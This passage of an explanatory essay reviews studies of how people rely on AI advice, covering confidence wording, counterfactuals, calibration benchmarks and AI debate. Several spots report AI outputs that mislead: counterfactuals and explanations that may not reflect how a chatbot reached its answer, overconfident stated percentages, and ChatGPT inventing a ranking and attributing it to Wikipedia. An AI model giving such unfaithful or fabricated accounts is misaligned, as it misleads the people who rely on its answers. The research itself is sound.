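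*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, seems to contradict the maze results, because its feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The results probably differ because the two kinds of explanation take different knowledge to check. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, however large the maze, but to see that an AI has given a feature too much weight, a reader has to know roughly how much weight it deserves.

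When people can check an answer themselves, a fuller explanation may work better than cognitive forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for shortest paths in a network or corrected short texts. Partial explanations, meant to make people complete the reasoning themselves, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that a counterfactual helps a lay user mainly when the error is in the data. Comparing the balance with a bank statement takes seconds, so *c* is low and *d* is high. When the error is in the system's rule, *d* stays low for an officer who doesn't know how borrowers usually repay, and neither a counterfactual nor a 30-second wait provides that knowledge.

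## Stated confidence and counter-arguments in language model answers

Suppose the loan officer pastes the application into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it. The reply recommends rejection in four paragraphs but gives no percentage. The officer has to guess how certain the recommendation is from phrases such as "clearly" or "may be a concern", and from how well the text reads. These phrases have no fixed meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analyzed five commercial language models and found that their use of such wording depended heavily on the conversation and the subject. A long reply also makes many claims, and readers have to work out which of the uncertain ones matter, a problem that *U-Lens* (2026) tries to solve.

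Counterfactual explanations also work differently with a chatbot. The search methods described earlier need a short list of inputs, such as salary and balance, and a model whose output a program can recompute for each altered application. A chatbot's input is free text, including the wording of the question and everything earlier in the conversation. If the officer asks what would have changed the answer, the chatbot simply generates more text, which might say that a balance of $30,000 would have led to approval. That figure doesn't come from a search, and it may be unrelated to how the chatbot produced its first answer. The officer could test it by submitting the altered application in a new conversation, ideally several times because replies vary.

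### What users infer from wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a language model's accuracy from its text. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. For each answer, they calculated a confidence score from the model's internal probabilities but didn't show it to participants. Participants read the answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

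The hidden scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this, because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

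In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some had a short one, and some had none. People's estimates closely followed the wording. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement of certainty).

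Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the hidden score, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so this was a simulation, but it suggests that matched wording would help people recognise doubtful answers.

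On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can do more than guess, for example by asking a colleague.

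Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the hidden scores warrant, but they tested neither. First, developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model writes its explanation after its answer, so the explanation may tend to support that answer. If the second reason is correct, a chatbot's counterfactual could have the same weakness, because it is also written after the answer.

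### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer questions instead of guessing when a chatbot's answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the language model they used was almost always wrong.

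In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could consult the AI, these figures fell to 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one:

| Experiment | Declined: no AI → AI | Right: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
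| 2, with payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, with payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, with payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the fourth experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does on the loan officer's screen, and the results were much the same. Across the conditions without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%), so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still did badly. Judging from the figures, people in the third experiment lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the AI and half a cent without it.

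Only the second experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 without payment and from 38 to 74 with payment. Part of this rise could be due to fewer people declining to answer, since those who decline presumably report low confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, the rest of the group without AI or payment would have averaged only about 36.

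Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and someone who has used chatbots for ordinary questions could reasonably expect better odds than that. The experiments clearly show the harm from deferring to a bad adviser, but they are weaker evidence that people were unreasonable to defer.

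They also can't show what a confidence score does, because the researchers never varied one, but they do provide a baseline for how far people defer to a chatbot's answer with no score attached. The confidence the researchers measured was people's certainty about their answers to these questions, many of which were taken from the AI. This is different from the gradual drift towards an AI's average score described earlier.

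### Showing or explaining the uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) varied how a language model's uncertainty was shown to users. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four. One group saw only the model's response. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

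The single score did not increase agreement with the AI, but it made people less confident in their own answers. Highlighting words did increase agreement. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but led people to check outside sources less, perhaps because seeing the scores felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The group with a single score is the closest counterpart to the loan officer's standalone score, and its results don't support the idea that showing any number increases deference. But the display was a bar showing how *uncertain* the model was, which may raise more doubt than "91% confident" would. Wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

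An explanation of the uncertainty might help people more than a number. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people who had no special expertise in fact-checking. Each participant saw eight claims with an AI's verdict of true or false, a percentage for its certainty, and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research:

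| How often people used the AI's verdict | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Verdict right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

Over-reliance was lowest when the explanation covered uncertainty, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People in that group also relied on correct verdicts slightly less often, so any real effect may have been to make them more cautious in general.

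The certainty percentage itself had a clearer effect. Across all groups, people used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims to make high certainty equally common on right and wrong verdicts, so people were following a number unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Every group saw this number, so the experiment can't show whether people would have used fewer wrong verdicts without it.

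Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused". In one example from the study, the AI judged a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. Its explanation listed one passage that raised its certainty and two that lowered it, so readers had to keep track of evidence for the claim, evidence against it, and the effect of each on the percentage. A reader could also easily take "31% certain" to mean that the verdict was probably wrong, as with the low scores in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

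Participants in all three groups said they relied on the documents more than on anything else, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Warren and colleagues think this access to evidence made up for differences between the explanations. An explanation may not help people catch mistakes if they read it instead of the evidence.

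Explanations that point to the evidence may do better. In the trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, appropriate switching was 12% higher when explanations cited specific clues from the question. However, the 23 players were experienced competitors, and the explanations were not randomly assigned. The improvement may have occurred because the AI systems that cited clues were better, not because of the citations.

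The players also seemed to judge explanations partly by surface features. Quotations and words shared with the question were among the best predictors of which explanation they followed, while signs of coherent reasoning were better predictors of whether the AI was right. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked highly for both. When players relied on the AIs' confidence scores to choose an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. Each AI system produced its scores differently, so 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another.

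### How well current models' stated confidence is calibrated

A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for a percentage confidence with each answer. The questions ranged from calculations to facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, almost the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was one of the newer models.

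Newer models are often better calibrated, but a model that is well calibrated on one task can be badly calibrated on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, and its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points. But in the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated in those tests.

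GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its answers in the question-answering tests a confidence of at least 90%. A user who knew about the 16-point gap could correct for it on average, but would still have little idea which answers to check. A related model's scores were more useful for ranking harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUC of 0.714.

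Newer models' judgments are also more consistent with the confidence they state. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they assessed other texts. A stated percentage is therefore a better summary of the model's judgment, but the judgment can still be wrong.

### Arguments for both sides

A chatbot can argue for either answer, so a designer could show the loan officer a case for approval beside the case for rejection. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried this with 80 people who checked difficult factual claims, 16 in each of five groups. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and another saw its arguments that the claim was true and that it was false, with no verdict. This is how often people in four of the groups judged the claims correctly:

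| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing people arguments for and against a claim, instead of ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, raised their accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At these rates, two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims. The group with two-sided arguments saw no verdict, so hiding the verdict may have caused some of the fall in over-reliance.

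The arguments for the false side sometimes contained invented facts. One false claim ranked a baseball manager third in career wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim misled some participants by repeating the wrong ranking and attributing it to Wikipedia. A chatbot asked to argue for approving a loan could also invent a strength that isn't in the application, though an officer could check that against the form.

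Later experiments had two AIs debate each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the adviser argued against a participant's correct answer, the participant abandoned it about half the time.

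People were also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Always stating 50%, which requires no information, would score 0.25, better than people did after hearing one adviser. Debate seemed especially useful to people who were unsure at first. Among those whose initial confidence was 40% or less, 12% of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 41% after hearing one adviser.

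But a real chatbot is usually right more than half the time. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If those rates held, people with an adviser that was wrong about 30% of the time would match the debate's 70.1%, and they would do better with a more accurate one. People might also trust an adviser more if they knew it was more accurate. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is a long time to spend on a routine loan application.

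*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that participants knew little about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the debate group started about 10 points lower and finished only about 9 points higher. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a final gap that size.

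People in both debate experiments, and in the two-sided condition of the fact-checking study, saw arguments without a recommended answer. The results therefore don't show what happens when a counter-argument appears beneath a recommendation already on the screen, as with the counter-explanations triggered by high trust. To get the benefits of a debate, a designer might have to remove the recommendation ("Reject") as well as the confidence score (91%).
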